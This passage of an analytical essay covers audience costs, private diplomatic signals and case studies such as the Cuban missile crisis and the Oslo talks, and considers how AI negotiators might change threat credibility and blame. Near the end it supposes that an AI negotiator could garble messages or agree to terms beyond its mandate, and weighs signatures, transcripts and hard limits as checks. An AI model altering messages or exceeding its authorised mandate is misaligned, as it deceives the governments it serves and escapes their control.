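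| Japan | +0.08 | −0.73 | −0.65 |
| Nigeria | +1.44 | −1.96 | −0.52 |
| All seven countries, 2023 | +0.19 | −0.85 | −0.66 |

The last column is the usual measure of audience costs. It is negative everywhere, though the average is only about half of the original American figure. The first column varies so much that its average is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hawkish people tend to reward a leader for using force, and dovish people to punish him. The researchers suggest that American involvement in the war in Ukraine may have made intervention more popular in their US sample.

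The middle column matters most for credibility. Once a leader has made a threat, he can no longer choose to have stayed out from the start, so only the difference between retreating and following through can bind him. Israelis punished an empty threat more than Nigerians did by the usual measure (0.75 against 0.52). But the penalty for retreating rather than following through was 0.20 in Israel and 1.96 in Nigeria. On these numbers, a threat would bind an Israeli leader far less than a Nigerian one, even though the Israeli leader's total audience cost is higher.

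Leaders can also reduce audience costs by explaining why they backed down. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that these costs shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information that made retreat prudent. In *Is There a Trump Effect* (2019), respondents punished Donald Trump, Barack Obama and an unnamed president alike for backing down, but less if the president said the retreat served the national interest.

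It isn't clear that voters should want to punish a leader who retreats. *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost*, by Scott Ashworth and Kristopher Ramsay, compares two views. In one, punishing leaders for backing down encourages resolve and improves the country's bargaining position. In the other, leaders often want to fight when citizens do not, so voters who worry about this have reason to welcome a retreat.

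### Leaders without voters

Fearon expected democracies to benefit most from audience costs. Jessica Weeks disagreed in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008). She argued that a dictator also faces audience costs if powerful people around him dislike backing down and can act together to punish him for it, and if foreigners can see that they might. In her statistical tests, democracies had no significant signaling advantage over most autocracies. Jessica Chen Weiss has described how the Chinese government allows nationalist protests during a dispute. This makes conceding more dangerous, because the protesters could turn on the government if it does.

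Some of the early evidence for a democratic advantage came from databases poorly suited to the question. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found that many of the disputes in them did not involve a relevant threat. When they built their own dataset of military threats in 2012, they found no relationship between a state's regime type and whether its threats worked.

Leaders who blame an AI negotiator for an unwise threat face different audiences in different countries. An elected leader may have to convince millions of people that the machine was at fault, while a party chief may have to convince twenty colleagues, some of whom probably know who approved the machine's instructions.

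### The historical record

In surveys, researchers tell respondents plainly that a president broke his word. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) doubt that news coverage makes this equally obvious in a real crisis. They searched crises since 1945 for signs that audience costs had affected what leaders did and found hardly any. The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying about a dozen crises between great powers.

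Snyder and Borghard looked for but did not find a clear case in which a leader threatened military action that the public opposed, and the public then punished him for not following through. Such a case would show that people cared about the broken threat itself. Publics that did punish weakness had usually wanted a hard line from the start, so it is hard to tell whether they minded the inconsistency or just the policy.

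The Fashoda crisis of 1898 shows how hard it is to tell whether a public threat is what keeps a government from backing down. Britain and France both claimed a stretch of the upper Nile, and the British government published its hard-line diplomatic correspondence, which observers thought had locked it into its position. But the British public was already furious with France, and hard-liners in the cabinet were pressing the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, to stand firm. He would have had trouble conceding even if he had published nothing.

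Leaders also avoid the specific threats that the theory requires, preferring to warn of "grave consequences" without saying what would trigger them. They can then back down by arguing that the opponent's action was not of the type they had warned about, that a concession elsewhere settled the matter, or that a boycott or a larger defense budget fulfilled the threat. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending it fighter aircraft, contrary to what Washington had believed. Fearon conceded in 1997 that leaders often make ambiguous threats and later back down, which does not fit his model.

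Defenders of the theory reply that historians are looking for evidence in the wrong place. Kenneth Schultz argued that the higher the audience cost, the less often anyone will see a leader incur it. Snyder and Borghard answer that a threat can bind a leader only if failing to carry it out risks punishment, and that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, so the punishment should be visible at least occasionally. Gartzke and his coauthor Yonatan Lupu were also ambivalent about audience costs, but the critics' case studies did not convince them. They argued that researchers need evidence of a causal mechanism, which is harder to detect than an effect.

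The surveys and the histories may both be right, because voters could dislike empty threats while leaders take care never to make a clear one. In that case, audience costs exist but matter less in real crises than Fearon supposed. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) similarly judge that several studies find audience costs, but that there is less evidence that these costs are usually large enough to commit a leader.

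Audience costs make a threat more credible only if the opponent notices them. A dictator may not follow the threatening country's politics closely enough to know what its voters would forgive. Most audience-cost experiments survey people in the country that makes the threat, but Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, point out that people in the target country may not perceive the costs, even if those costs are real.

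### When a leader can blame the machine

A leader who backs down from a threat issued by an AI negotiator has another excuse. He can say that the software worded the message too strongly, or that he never intended to go that far. If voters accept this, part of the audience cost disappears.

Let d be the share of the blame that voters move from the leader to the machine, its makers or the officials who ran it. The leader's own cost of backing down is then c(1 − d). In the example, c is 0.4 and fighting costs him 0.3, so he fights only if

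0.4(1 − d) > 0.3,

which means that d must be less than one quarter. If voters excuse him for more than that, he will back down, and an opponent who understands this stops believing the threat.

A threat with a higher audience cost can lose more of the blame and still bind the leader. An audience cost of 0.8 would bind the leader until d reached 62.5 percent, while one of 0.33 would stop doing so once d passed about 9 percent. The opponent also has to guess d, and it may doubt a threat that would have bound the leader.

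How much the president delegates to an AI should affect whom voters blame. If the AI only helps draft a speech that the president delivers, voters have little reason to blame anyone else. If an AI negotiator chooses the words during talks and the other side publishes them, the president can more plausibly claim that they were never his.

The leader could easily close off this way out by repeating the threat himself. If he does, d falls toward zero and the machine's role hardly matters. If he pointedly declines, the opponent may conclude that he wants to be able to back down. A threat made only by the machine would then work like the vague warnings leaders already favor, which let them test an opponent's reaction without committing to much.

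The split in the Kertzer and Brutger experiment also suggests that voters might blame the machine for making an aggressive threat but blame the leader for not following through, because a human decided to retreat. Delegation would then reduce the political penalty for making threats without making them less credible, so a leader might threaten more often and still intend to follow through.

### What experiments on blame show

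People can escape blame by letting someone else make an unpleasant decision. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher had participants choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or leave the choice to another participant. The other players could then punish them. Delegating the choice effectively shifted responsibility, and this was a strong motive to delegate.

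Machines may be even better scapegoats than people. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, reports a laboratory experiment in which people who delegated to a machine avoided punishment for harmful results more easily than those who delegated to another person.

*Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (James Igoe Walsh, 2015) reports a survey experiment on military force in which people still held political and military leaders responsible when autonomous weapons were involved. They also blamed the designers and programmers. If voters blame designers and programmers without blaming the leader any less, d stays at zero.

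None of these experiments involved a broken threat. The participants judged people who had caused harm, whereas a leader who backs down may have prevented some. The leader has also made a public commitment, or let a machine make one, while the players in the experiments had made no promises. The results make some blame-shifting plausible, but they cannot show whether d would be above or below one quarter.

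### When voters object to the delegation itself

Voters might also be angrier at a leader who let software threaten a war than at one who made the threat himself. Whether their anger would make the software's threat more credible depends on when they punish him.

| When voters punish the leader for delegating | Effect on the threat |
|---|---|
| Whatever he does next | He makes fewer threats, but those he makes are no more credible |
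| Only if he backs down | More credible |
| Only if he fights | Less credible |

Suppose voters shift half the blame to the machine, so that the leader's audience cost falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If they also penalize him by 0.15 for having delegated, but only when the threat proves empty, he loses 0.35 by backing down and the threat is credible again. But if they also resent fighting a war that began with a threat the machine made, and this lowers the value of fighting by 0.1, to −0.4, he backs down because fighting is now the worse option.

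Public anger seems plausible whether a president backs down from an AI's threat or carries it out. An opposition party could accuse a president who retreats of letting a computer humiliate the country, or accuse a president who fights of letting a computer start a war.

### The missing experiment

No experiment appears to have tested audience costs for threats issued by an AI system. Schwartz and Horowitz studied automated nuclear threats, but they surveyed people in the threatened country, not those who might punish the leader for abandoning the threat.

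A direct test could adapt the existing surveys. Respondents would all read about the same crisis, but the threat would come from the president, a human envoy or an AI negotiator. The government would then stay out, back down or fight, as in Trager and Vavreck's study. Respondents would rate the president and say whom they blamed. Some would also read that the president had approved the threat beforehand, and others that he had learned of it from the news. The most important result would be whether the gap in approval between a president who fights and one who backs down is smaller when an AI made the threat.

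The experiment would have to be large. In the 2023 American sample, backing down instead of following through lowered approval by 1.02 points, so shifting a quarter of the blame would change that drop by only about 0.26 points. Individual answers had a standard deviation of almost 1.9. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a shift, researchers would need roughly 1,700 people in each of four groups (human or AI, fighting or backing down), or close to 7,000 in all.

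They would also need a sample from the target country, since a threat works only if the opponent expects voters to punish the leader for backing down. If American voters wouldn't excuse a president for backing down from a threat his AI made, but Chinese officials thought they would, the threat would fail to deter and the president might still have to carry it out.

### Cover for a concession

Blame-shifting can also help to prevent a war. Giving up territory hurts leaders politically even if they never threatened anyone, and some avoid settlements that would benefit their country. In *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* (2006), Todd Allee and Paul Huth argued that this is why governments sometimes take territorial disputes to an international court or an arbitrator. A leader who expects heavy criticism for a voluntary concession can blame the judges for the same loss.

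In the earlier dispute, war is worth 0.5 to A. Suppose B offers A a share of 0.55, but voters would make A's leader pay 0.1 for accepting less than they had hoped for. If he weighs that price against the territory, the deal is worth 0.45 to him and he refuses it. If a court orders the same division and takes a share d of the blame, the deal is worth

0.55 − 0.1(1 − d),

which is more than 0.5 once d passes one half. He can then accept a settlement that both countries prefer to war.

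An AI-drafted compromise might provide similar political cover. Two governments could ask a system to propose a border, and each could tell its voters that the process was impartial. Court rulings provide this cover partly because judges are independent and both governments agreed to submit the case before they knew who would win. A system that one government owns and can instruct has neither advantage, and voters might reasonably suspect that their leader had ordered the answer he wanted. A jointly chosen system would be more persuasive, especially if both sides had promised in advance to accept its proposal. No one has yet tested whether voters would forgive a concession because an AI system had recommended it.

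A leader who can blame an AI for concessions also loses some of the bargaining advantage that Putnam saw in domestic opposition. If state A's leader has this cover, state B has less reason to believe that opposition at home prevents him from conceding. A might get a deal more often but on worse terms. B would most like A's leader to have this cover and its own leader to have none.

A government cannot easily limit blaming its AI negotiator to the times when doing so is useful. If voters accept that the AI is responsible for what it says, they may forgive the government for both an abandoned threat and an unpopular compromise. Opponents who see this will fear the government's threats less and win concessions more easily.

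### Signals whose meaning a state fixes in advance

A leader whose audience costs are too small to bind him could send a sunk cost signal instead, but this is normally expensive because it has to discourage less resolute leaders from imitating it. Sawada and colleagues show that a state can avoid most of this expense if it commits to a signaling rule before it knows how resolute it will be.

In one illustration, a defender holds something that a challenger wants. A resolute defender values it at 3 and will fight for it, while an irresolute defender values it at 0.8 and will give it up if attacked. Challengers always attack if they expect no resistance, but stay away 40 percent of the time if they expect a fight. An irresolute defender who passes for resolute therefore gains 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and a resolute defender must spend at least that much, perhaps on military exercises, to prove itself.

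Now suppose the defender adopts a binding rule before any crisis: it will hold a small exercise costing 0.1 if it turns out to be resolute, and do nothing otherwise. The challenger knows the rule, so the small exercise is as informative as the expensive one. An irresolute defender would still like to hold the exercise, but the rule forbids it.

The state can save even more by reversing what the exercises mean. If it is likely to be resolute, the rule should require exercises only when it turns out not to be. A resolute defender then holds no exercises, and the challenger takes their absence as a sign of resolve. The table shows the average cost of signaling if the defender has an 80 percent chance of being resolute.

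| | Who pays | Cost of the signal | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Resolute defender | 0.32 | 0.256 |
| Rule with the usual meaning | Resolute defender | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Rule with the meaning reversed | Irresolute defender | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Under all three arrangements, the challenger learns which kind of defender it faces, and the chance of war is the same. The rarer kind should take the costly action, so in the model that action changes from a sign of resolve to a sign of its absence once the chance of a resolute defender passes one half. The rule restricts only how the state signals, so the state can still decide whether to fight once it is attacked.

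Sawada and colleagues find that audience costs work better than this rule if they can be made large enough, because a defender whose threat succeeds then loses nothing. In the same illustration, the audience cost would have to exceed 0.533, not just 0.32, because a bluffer incurs it only when challenged, which happens 60 percent of the time. Below that level, irresolute defenders begin to bluff, and challengers respond by testing more threats. Some of those threats come from resolute defenders, so war becomes more likely. The fixed rule is then better for the defender, provided the defender has a signal with a low enough cost.

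Their paper doesn't discuss AI negotiators, but its result bears on the problem of blame. The largest audience cost the defender can create in this illustration is 0.6, slightly more than the 0.533 needed to prevent bluffing. If an AI negotiator issued the threat and took more than one ninth of the blame, the cost would fall below 0.533 and bluffing would begin. A leader in that position might do better to have military exercises set by law than to have an AI make threats for him.

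The paper suggests making the rule binding through both laws and automated algorithms. DEFCON, the American system of military readiness levels, already links conditions to visible and costly measures. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviets would notice any reduction in the alert and that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. Sawada and colleagues propose that an automated system could assess the state's resolve and carry out the prescribed action, such as expending ammunition without hurting anyone.

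A government would be tempted to override such a system, just as it would be tempted to break a fixed mandate. Under the reversed rule, an irresolute defender is supposed to spend 0.1 on an exercise that reveals its weakness. If it secretly overrides the system and does nothing, it saves the 0.1 and gains 0.32 by passing for resolute, so it would break the rule unless the penalty were at least 0.42. Under the rule with the usual meaning, it would gain only 0.22, because it would have to pay for the exercise to pass for resolute. The reversed rule is therefore both the cheapest and the one a government gains most by breaking. Sawada and colleagues leave the case in which a state can interfere with its algorithm to future research.

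The algorithm would also have to measure resolve. It could use data on ships and budgets, but officials would have to tell it how much the government cared about the territory, and they could lie without changing the code. A law could tie the signal to something outsiders can check, such as a parliamentary vote on funding for the territory's defense. But the challenger could then watch the vote itself, so the algorithm would add little.

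## Why secret offers can be believed

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) argues that a private message can be informative even when the sender gives up nothing by sending it. Voters can't punish a leader for abandoning a threat they never heard, so if credibility came mainly from these audience costs, opponents would ignore private messages. The paper's example is from the autumn of 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately and delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. No German voter knew of the reply, yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria.

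### What a bluffer risks in private

One reason to believe a secret offer is that the state making it wants to be believed next time. Anne Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2002) models diplomacy as cheap talk between states that keep meeting in new disputes. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate for a while and is less likely to get what it wants. A state may therefore do better to admit that it won't fight over a minor issue, so that others believe it when it says it will fight over a major one.

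The soft B in the first example could gain 0.20 by passing for tough. Suppose that if A calls the bluff, nobody believes B in its next five disputes, and that being believed is worth 0.05 to B in each. B then risks losing 0.25. If q is the chance that A calls the bluff, B should bluff only when

0.20(1 − q) > 0.25q,

or when q is below 44 percent. Reputation therefore keeps B honest only if A tests its word fairly often.

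Scholars disagree about whether leaders track each other's records this way. Trager thinks they do, but doubts that this explains what happened in 1876, because Germany's answer was so noncommittal that Russia could hardly have caught Germany in a lie.

*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) looks at the state that receives the threat, B, whose leader also faces a public at home. A private threat may be less credible than a public one, but it is easier to give in to because B's leader avoids humiliation. Suppose B would lose 0.4 from war and 0.2 from conceding, plus another 0.15 from embarrassment if it concedes to a public threat. B gives in only if it thinks a public threat is at least 87.5 percent likely to be real, or a private one at least 50 percent likely.

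Kurizaki's example is the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada. In 1903, Theodore Roosevelt privately let British leaders know that if a joint tribunal failed to settle the dispute, he would ask Congress for authority to run the line where the United States claimed it. The British member of the tribunal then voted with the Americans on most points. The British government could present the result as a legal ruling rather than as surrender to a threat.

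Trager's own explanation is that a threat can provoke a dangerous reaction. A state that believes it has an enemy may arm, find new allies or strike first. Suppose B gives in to half of A's threats and otherwise turns against A, which leaves A worse off by 0.2. A's expected gain from threatening is then 0.5v − 0.1, where v is the value of the concession to A. A gains by threatening if v is 0.5, but loses if v is 0.1 and so keeps quiet. B can learn something from the threat, even though A gave up nothing to send it, because the risk of B's reaction deters bluffers.

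The same reaction can lead a determined state to hide its intentions. If A expects a fight anyway, a warning would only give B time to prepare, so A may say nothing. Sometimes B would have given in if warned, and the two then fight a war that one message could have prevented. An opponent's silence is therefore poor evidence of weakness.

The size of a demand can also reveal a state's resolve. In *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, Trager points out that a state that asks for a lot may lose a smaller concession it could have had peacefully. Suppose B will concede 0.1 without a fight, but is equally likely to concede or fight if A demands 0.3. If A values war at −0.2, the larger demand is worth 0.05 on average, so A should take the 0.1. If A is more resolute and values war at 0, the larger demand is worth 0.15 on average, so A should make it.

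### Public and private words in the Berlin crisis

In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) used more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63 to test whether private messages matter. The Soviet Union was trying to push the Western powers out of West Berlin, and American officials had to judge whether it would use force.

The private statements came from State Department cables reporting conversations with Soviet officials. The public ones came from a CIA service that translated Soviet broadcasts and press releases. Internal White House papers showed how American leaders interpreted both. The researchers split the documents into 300-word passages, classified a sample by hand, and trained a statistical model to estimate whether each remaining passage expressed Soviet willingness to use force, or American concern about it. They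 also collected hostile actions from newspaper reports. In an April 2018 draft, whose numbers differ slightly from the published ones, 81 of the 91 actions involved stopping or detaining military convoys or transports.

The table gives the draft's estimates of how much one more signal increased the number of White House documents expressing concern, as a share of the weekly average. The signals include only statements by senior Soviet officials.

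| | Immediate increase | Long-run increase |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Private statement | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| Public statement | 1.1% | 2.8% |

Actions mattered most. Private statements mattered more than public ones, the reverse of what audience cost theory would suggest. Katagiri and Min attribute the weaker effect of public statements to noise, since a public speech addresses allies, rivals and people at home at once, and there were far more public statements than anyone could read. They cite John F. Kennedy's October 1961 letter to Nikita Khrushchev, in which he said their private correspondence could be free of Cold War polemics because each man would be writing only to the other.

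All the effects were small. The White House produced about 2.5 documents expressing worry a week, and it took seven or eight private threats to add one more. The estimate for public statements is also so imprecise that the gap between public and private effects among senior officials could be due to chance. And because the method relies on timing, if Soviet diplomats spoke more harshly in weeks when the White House was already worried, their words would look more influential than they were.

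The study is also a weak test of audience costs, because the threats came from a dictatorship whose leader faced no voters. It supports the narrower conclusion that the White House paid attention to private statements that, according to theory, should have been worthless.

### The Jupiter missiles

A year after that letter, the Soviet Union installed nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 27 October 1962, Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its 15 Jupiter missiles from Turkey in return for the withdrawal of the Soviet missiles. That night the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, met alone with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

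According to Dobrynin's (1962) *Cable* to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Robert Kennedy said the United States was determined to get rid of the missiles in Cuba, by bombing them if necessary, and mentioned generals who were "itching for a fight". If the Soviet Union withdrew them, the United States would end its naval blockade and promise not to invade Cuba. When Dobrynin asked about the American missiles in Turkey, Kennedy said the president saw no insurmountable difficulty in removing them. But the president needed four to five months and could say nothing about it in public, because NATO had formally decided to put the missiles there and a unilateral withdrawal would tear the alliance apart. Kennedy wanted an answer the next day, though he called this a request rather than an ultimatum.

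Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would withdraw his missiles. He also sent a private letter that put the Turkish deal in writing, which Robert Kennedy returned on 30 October. In a telegram that day, Dobrynin quoted Kennedy as saying that such letters could surface one day and do "irreparable harm to my political career". Kennedy confirmed the understanding but would guarantee it only with his word.

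Moscow had reason to worry, because the Soviet missiles would leave Cuba first and the Americans could then keep theirs in Turkey. The documents suggest several reasons to trust the Americans anyway, but we can only infer which of these persuaded Khrushchev.

Robert Kennedy himself gave Dobrynin a reason to believe the offer. He pointed out that earlier that year the president had promised Khrushchev, also orally, to withdraw some American troops from Thailand, and had done so. Keeping that promise made the next one easier to believe, which fits Sartori's argument. Kennedy also invited Dobrynin to check with two other officials who knew of the deal, and the Soviets would be able to see whether the missiles left Turkey.

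The promise was also easy to keep. Secretary of State Dean Rusk later wrote that the Jupiters were coming out anyway. Breaking it would have been risky, because Moscow could have revealed the deal. Suppose the president's loss from removing the missiles was 0.05 and his loss from exposure would have been 0.5. He would then keep his word if he thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that Moscow would reveal the deal and be believed. By explaining how badly a leak would hurt the president, Robert Kennedy also told Moscow how it could punish a broken promise.

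Returning the letter weakened that punishment, since an oral deal is easier to deny. Dobrynin took it back without waiting for instructions. He reasoned that refusing would only weaken Kennedy's assurances and leaving the letter with him would harm future dealings. But Moscow still had the text, and Soviet officials released it three decades later.

Moscow had its own reasons to stay silent. If it had revealed the deal before the missiles left, the president could have called it off. Revealing it afterwards would have been less risky, but it would have damaged a channel that both sides wanted to keep using. Silence hurt Khrushchev considerably, because the world saw him retreat and did not see what he had received. Secrecy mainly protected the president, who had made the threat, whereas in Kurizaki's model it protects the leader who gives in to one.

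The Americans kept the promise slightly late. According to *Pot Pie Withdrawal*, a history of the missiles' removal, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the president on 25 April 1963 that the last Jupiter in Turkey had come down the day before. Carrying out the deal also made it easier to guess. Italian contacts of Henry Kissinger suspected a secret bargain partly because the removals had a deadline of 1 April, according to an account on the website Portside.

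### What the secret did to the lessons of the crisis

According to the same account, nine American officials knew of the offer, though Robert Kennedy had told Dobrynin that only two knew besides the president and, implicitly, himself. Vice President Lyndon Johnson, who became president a year later, was not one of the nine, and as far as he knew, the United States had stood firm and won.

The White House encouraged that version. Within weeks, two journalists close to Kennedy wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had "wanted to trade U.S. bases for Cuban bases". Kennedy had secretly made that trade himself, as Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) points out. The National Security Archive (2022) quotes the historian Sheldon Stern, who judged that the article fitted the administration's cover story perfectly.

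The promise became public slowly. Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969 after his death, disclosed the assurance about Turkey but played down the bargain. Its editor, Theodore Sorensen, admitted twenty years later that he had cut the passages that made the bargain explicit. In 1982, several of President Kennedy's former advisers discussed the promise in Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, but still insisted that it could not be a "deal". Bernstein concluded in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, based on newly declassified papers, that the president had made a hedged promise and had been more flexible in private than his admirers or critics had realized.

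For years, then, anyone who studied the crisis to learn how threats work had an incomplete record. Kennedy's public blockade is a standard example of a specific threat, but the settlement combined it with a concession. A leader who believed that firmness alone had moved Khrushchev would have had less reason to offer the next opponent anything, though it is hard to show that this false belief changed any later decision.

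### Oslo: replacing professors with officials

The talks that led to the 1993 agreement between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) began with two Israelis who, unlike Robert Kennedy, had no obvious authority. Israeli law prohibited contact with PLO officials until 19 January 1993. The next day, the historian Yair Hirschfeld and his former student Ron Pundak met Ahmed Qurei, who ran the PLO's finances, in Sarpsborg, near Oslo. The Norwegian research institute Fafo provided the cover of an academic seminar.

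Israel's deputy foreign minister, Yossi Beilin, had encouraged the professors, but the government could say they spoke only for themselves. Over the next seven months it gave up that excuse in stages.

| 1993 | Who represented Israel | What the PLO could infer |
|---|---|---|
| January | Hirschfeld and Pundak | Somebody in the government is curious |
| May | Uri Savir, head of the foreign ministry's staff | The foreign minister and prime minister know, and accept the risk of exposure |
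| June | Joel Singer, a former military lawyer whom Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin trusted | Rabin is checking a text he might sign |
| August | Foreign Minister Shimon Peres | The government is ready to commit itself |

The right-hand column is an inference, but the theories explain why it is reasonable. A government that only wanted to find out how far the PLO would go could have left the professors in place. If the press had discovered Savir there, Rabin would have had to explain why his government was negotiating with an organization it publicly refused to deal with. An insincere government would have wanted to avoid that risk. Singer's arrival was also informative, because he had long lists of questions about the draft, and a government that intended to abandon the text would not have needed precise answers.

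The PLO sent an official, Qurei, from the beginning. This was a weaker signal, because the PLO wanted recognition and gained it in part just by taking part in the talks. It still had to show that Qurei could deliver what he agreed to. In August, Peres settled the last points by telephone from Stockholm with Yasser Arafat's office in Tunis, with the Norwegian foreign minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, on the line. The calls left little doubt that both leaders had agreed. Peres watched the negotiators initial the text in Oslo on the night of 19 August, and the public signing followed in Washington on 13 September.

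Secrecy kept opponents from wrecking the talks, but it also left them unprepared for the result. Israel and the Palestinians meanwhile had official delegations negotiating in Washington, and neither knew about the talks in Norway. The head of the Palestinian delegation, Haidar Abdel-Shafi, criticized the agreement and stayed away from the signing. The Israeli parliament approved it by 61 votes to 50. Keeping the circle small also meant that the PLO negotiated for months without a lawyer, while the Israeli team had Singer.

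Anthony Wanis-St. John argues in *Back Channel Negotiation* (2011) that back channels make breakthroughs easier and lasting peace harder, because the people left out can still attack the agreement later. Oslo fits the second claim. Hamas carried out suicide bombings, an Israeli settler murdered 29 Palestinians in Hebron in 1994, and an Israeli who opposed the agreement assassinated Rabin in 1995. But these groups would probably have fought any compromise, however it was negotiated. The deal also postponed the hardest issues, including Jerusalem, refugees and settlements, which gave both sides more reasons to fight. The open talks in Washington had produced little in almost two years, so the alternative to secret talks may have been no agreement.

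### Whether a machine is easier to disown

No government is known to have used an AI negotiator in a secret channel, so any claim about what one would change there is inferred from the theories and these two cases.

A government can disown an offer by denying that it sent the message or that the sender had authority. Hirschfeld's status made the second denial easy. Software might make it easier still, since a ministry could blame a faulty model or an unauthorized test, and there would be no human negotiator to contradict it publicly. The other side knows this too, so if A can withdraw an offer without penalty by blaming the machine, B should treat the offer as a question about what B would accept.

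At Oslo, Israel solved this problem by sending more senior people. An AI negotiator has no rank, and using a more capable model would not show that the prime minister had approved anything. The nearest equivalent would be for a minister to join the talks or sign the AI's offer with a digital key that only the minister controls. A signed offer is much harder to disown than anything Robert Kennedy said to Dobrynin, so it could be too dangerous to send.

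Off-the-record messaging, which Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and Eric Brewer proposed in 2004, avoids this problem by having the two parties share a secret key. B can tell that a message came from A, because nobody else has the key. But B could have forged the message with the same key, so B can't prove to a journalist that A wrote it. This is close to what Kennedy wanted when he returned the letter. The method would not protect a government whose voters believe a leak without proof, and it would make it harder for B to punish a broken promise.

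### Logs and copies

Robert Kennedy feared that a single letter would leak. An AI negotiator produces text at every step, and unless someone prevents it, copies remain on the operator's servers, in backups and perhaps with the company that supplies the model. These copies may include the mandate as well as the messages. A leaked letter would have shown what Kennedy offered, but a leaked mandate would also have shown what else he was willing to give up.

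An AI channel might also require more people to know the secret. If each person who knows it has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of a leak that year is about 9 percent with nine people and about 33 percent with forty, including engineers and security staff. A government could keep the group small by running the system on an isolated computer, and the system might replace some interpreters and secretaries. The risk of a leak will depend mostly on who runs the channel.

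A state could also delete the logs, but then it couldn't check what its negotiator had promised. Talks between human negotiators have the same problem. The historian Hilde Henriksen Waage, who studied Norway's role in the secret Oslo talks, reported in 2008 that the files on them were missing from the Norwegian foreign ministry's archives.

Better records make promises riskier by making a damaging leak more likely, but that same risk might make the promises more believable. In the Jupiter example, the president kept his word if the chance of a damaging leak was above 10 percent. A complete log in Moscow's hands would have raised that chance. But AI can also produce convincing fake transcripts, so the public may not believe a genuine one. Leaks would then do less damage, and the threat of one would be a weaker guarantee.

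### Seriousness and cheap channels

Diplomats might be insulted if a government sent a machine to discuss war, because doing so takes none of a senior official's time and risks nobody's career. Sending professors to the Oslo talks also required little of Israel, but the PLO accepted them as a start. A machine might be acceptable for the same purpose, as long as officials replaced it once the talks became serious.

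Trager's theory suggests that the messenger may matter less for threats. If B is sure that A's government authorized a threat, B will arm or look for allies whether a machine or an ambassador delivered it, so A runs the same risk either way. The machine's low status would weaken the threat only if it made B doubt the authorization.

Opening a secret channel has been informative partly because it involved trouble and risk. Suppose government B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that government A seriously wants a settlement. A serious government would open a channel 90 percent of the time, and an unserious one, put off by the risk, only 10 percent of the time. If A opens one, B should raise its estimate to 79 percent. But if an AI negotiator makes channels so easy and safe to open that unserious governments do it 80 percent of the time, B's estimate should rise only to 33 percent.

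Making private messages easy to send could also undo the advantage that Katagiri and Min found in private diplomacy. They argue that private words stood out because there were fewer of them and each had a single audience. If they are right, a ministry that receives a thousand machine-written proposals a day would struggle to pick out the ones that matter, as analysts did with Soviet broadcasts. It might use its own AI to sort the proposals, and the other side would learn to write for that system.

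An offer that takes little effort to send can be informative if its content is dangerous to the sender. Robert Kennedy's promise would have embarrassed the president whether it came by telephone, by letter or through a machine, as long as Moscow could show where it came from.

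## Intermediaries who garble messages or exceed their instructions

An opponent can respond sensibly to a secret offer only if it arrives as the sender intended. Human go-betweens have often changed messages, delivered false ones or agreed to terms nobody had approved, and an AI negotiator could do the same.

Software allows some safeguards that a private lunch does not. A government can sign its messages digitally, keep full transcripts, or set hard limits on authority (checks outside the model that block anything beyond its mandate). The table shows how much each safeguard would help with five kinds of failure.

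| Failure | Signed messages | Full transcripts | Hard limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or softened content | Help if the principal signs the exact words | Reveal the change, perhaps too late | Little help |
| No proof of authority | Help | Little help | Little help |
| Agent deceived by its own principal | No help | No help | No help |
| Rival channels | Little help, since both may be genuine | Help only if both teams can read them | Little help |
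| Deal beyond the mandate | Help if only the principal can sign | Reveal it afterwards | Help, but may block useful ideas |

### An offer that each man credited to the other

On 26 October 1962, the day before Robert Kennedy's meeting with Dobrynin, the ABC News reporter John Scali had lunch in Washington with Aleksandr Feklisov, the head of the KGB's station there. Scali then took what he believed was a Soviet offer to the State Department. Under its terms, the Soviet Union would dismantle its missile bases in Cuba under UN supervision, Fidel Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would promise not to invade. Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought it was the first concrete Soviet offer of the crisis.

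According to Fursenko and Naftali's *Using KGB Documents*, Feklisov told Moscow almost the reverse. In his cable, a frightened Scali wondered aloud why Castro couldn't offer to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to attack Cuba. Feklisov didn't treat this as an American offer. Fursenko and Naftali think the two men, both afraid of war, fell back on a formula that UN Secretary-General U Thant and others had already suggested. The two historians doubt anyone will ever establish who raised it at lunch.

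The confusion affected how Washington read a private letter from Khrushchev that arrived the same afternoon. The letter promised only that future Soviet ships would carry no weapons to Cuba, but together with Scali's report it looked like an acceptable deal. When Khrushchev publicly demanded the removal of the Jupiters the next day, the Americans thought he was now asking for more, and they sent Scali to complain. But Moscow had not made the offer that Scali reported. Feklisov's cable reached Moscow nearly a day after Khrushchev's letter had gone out, and it then sat in the KGB chairman's office for four hours.

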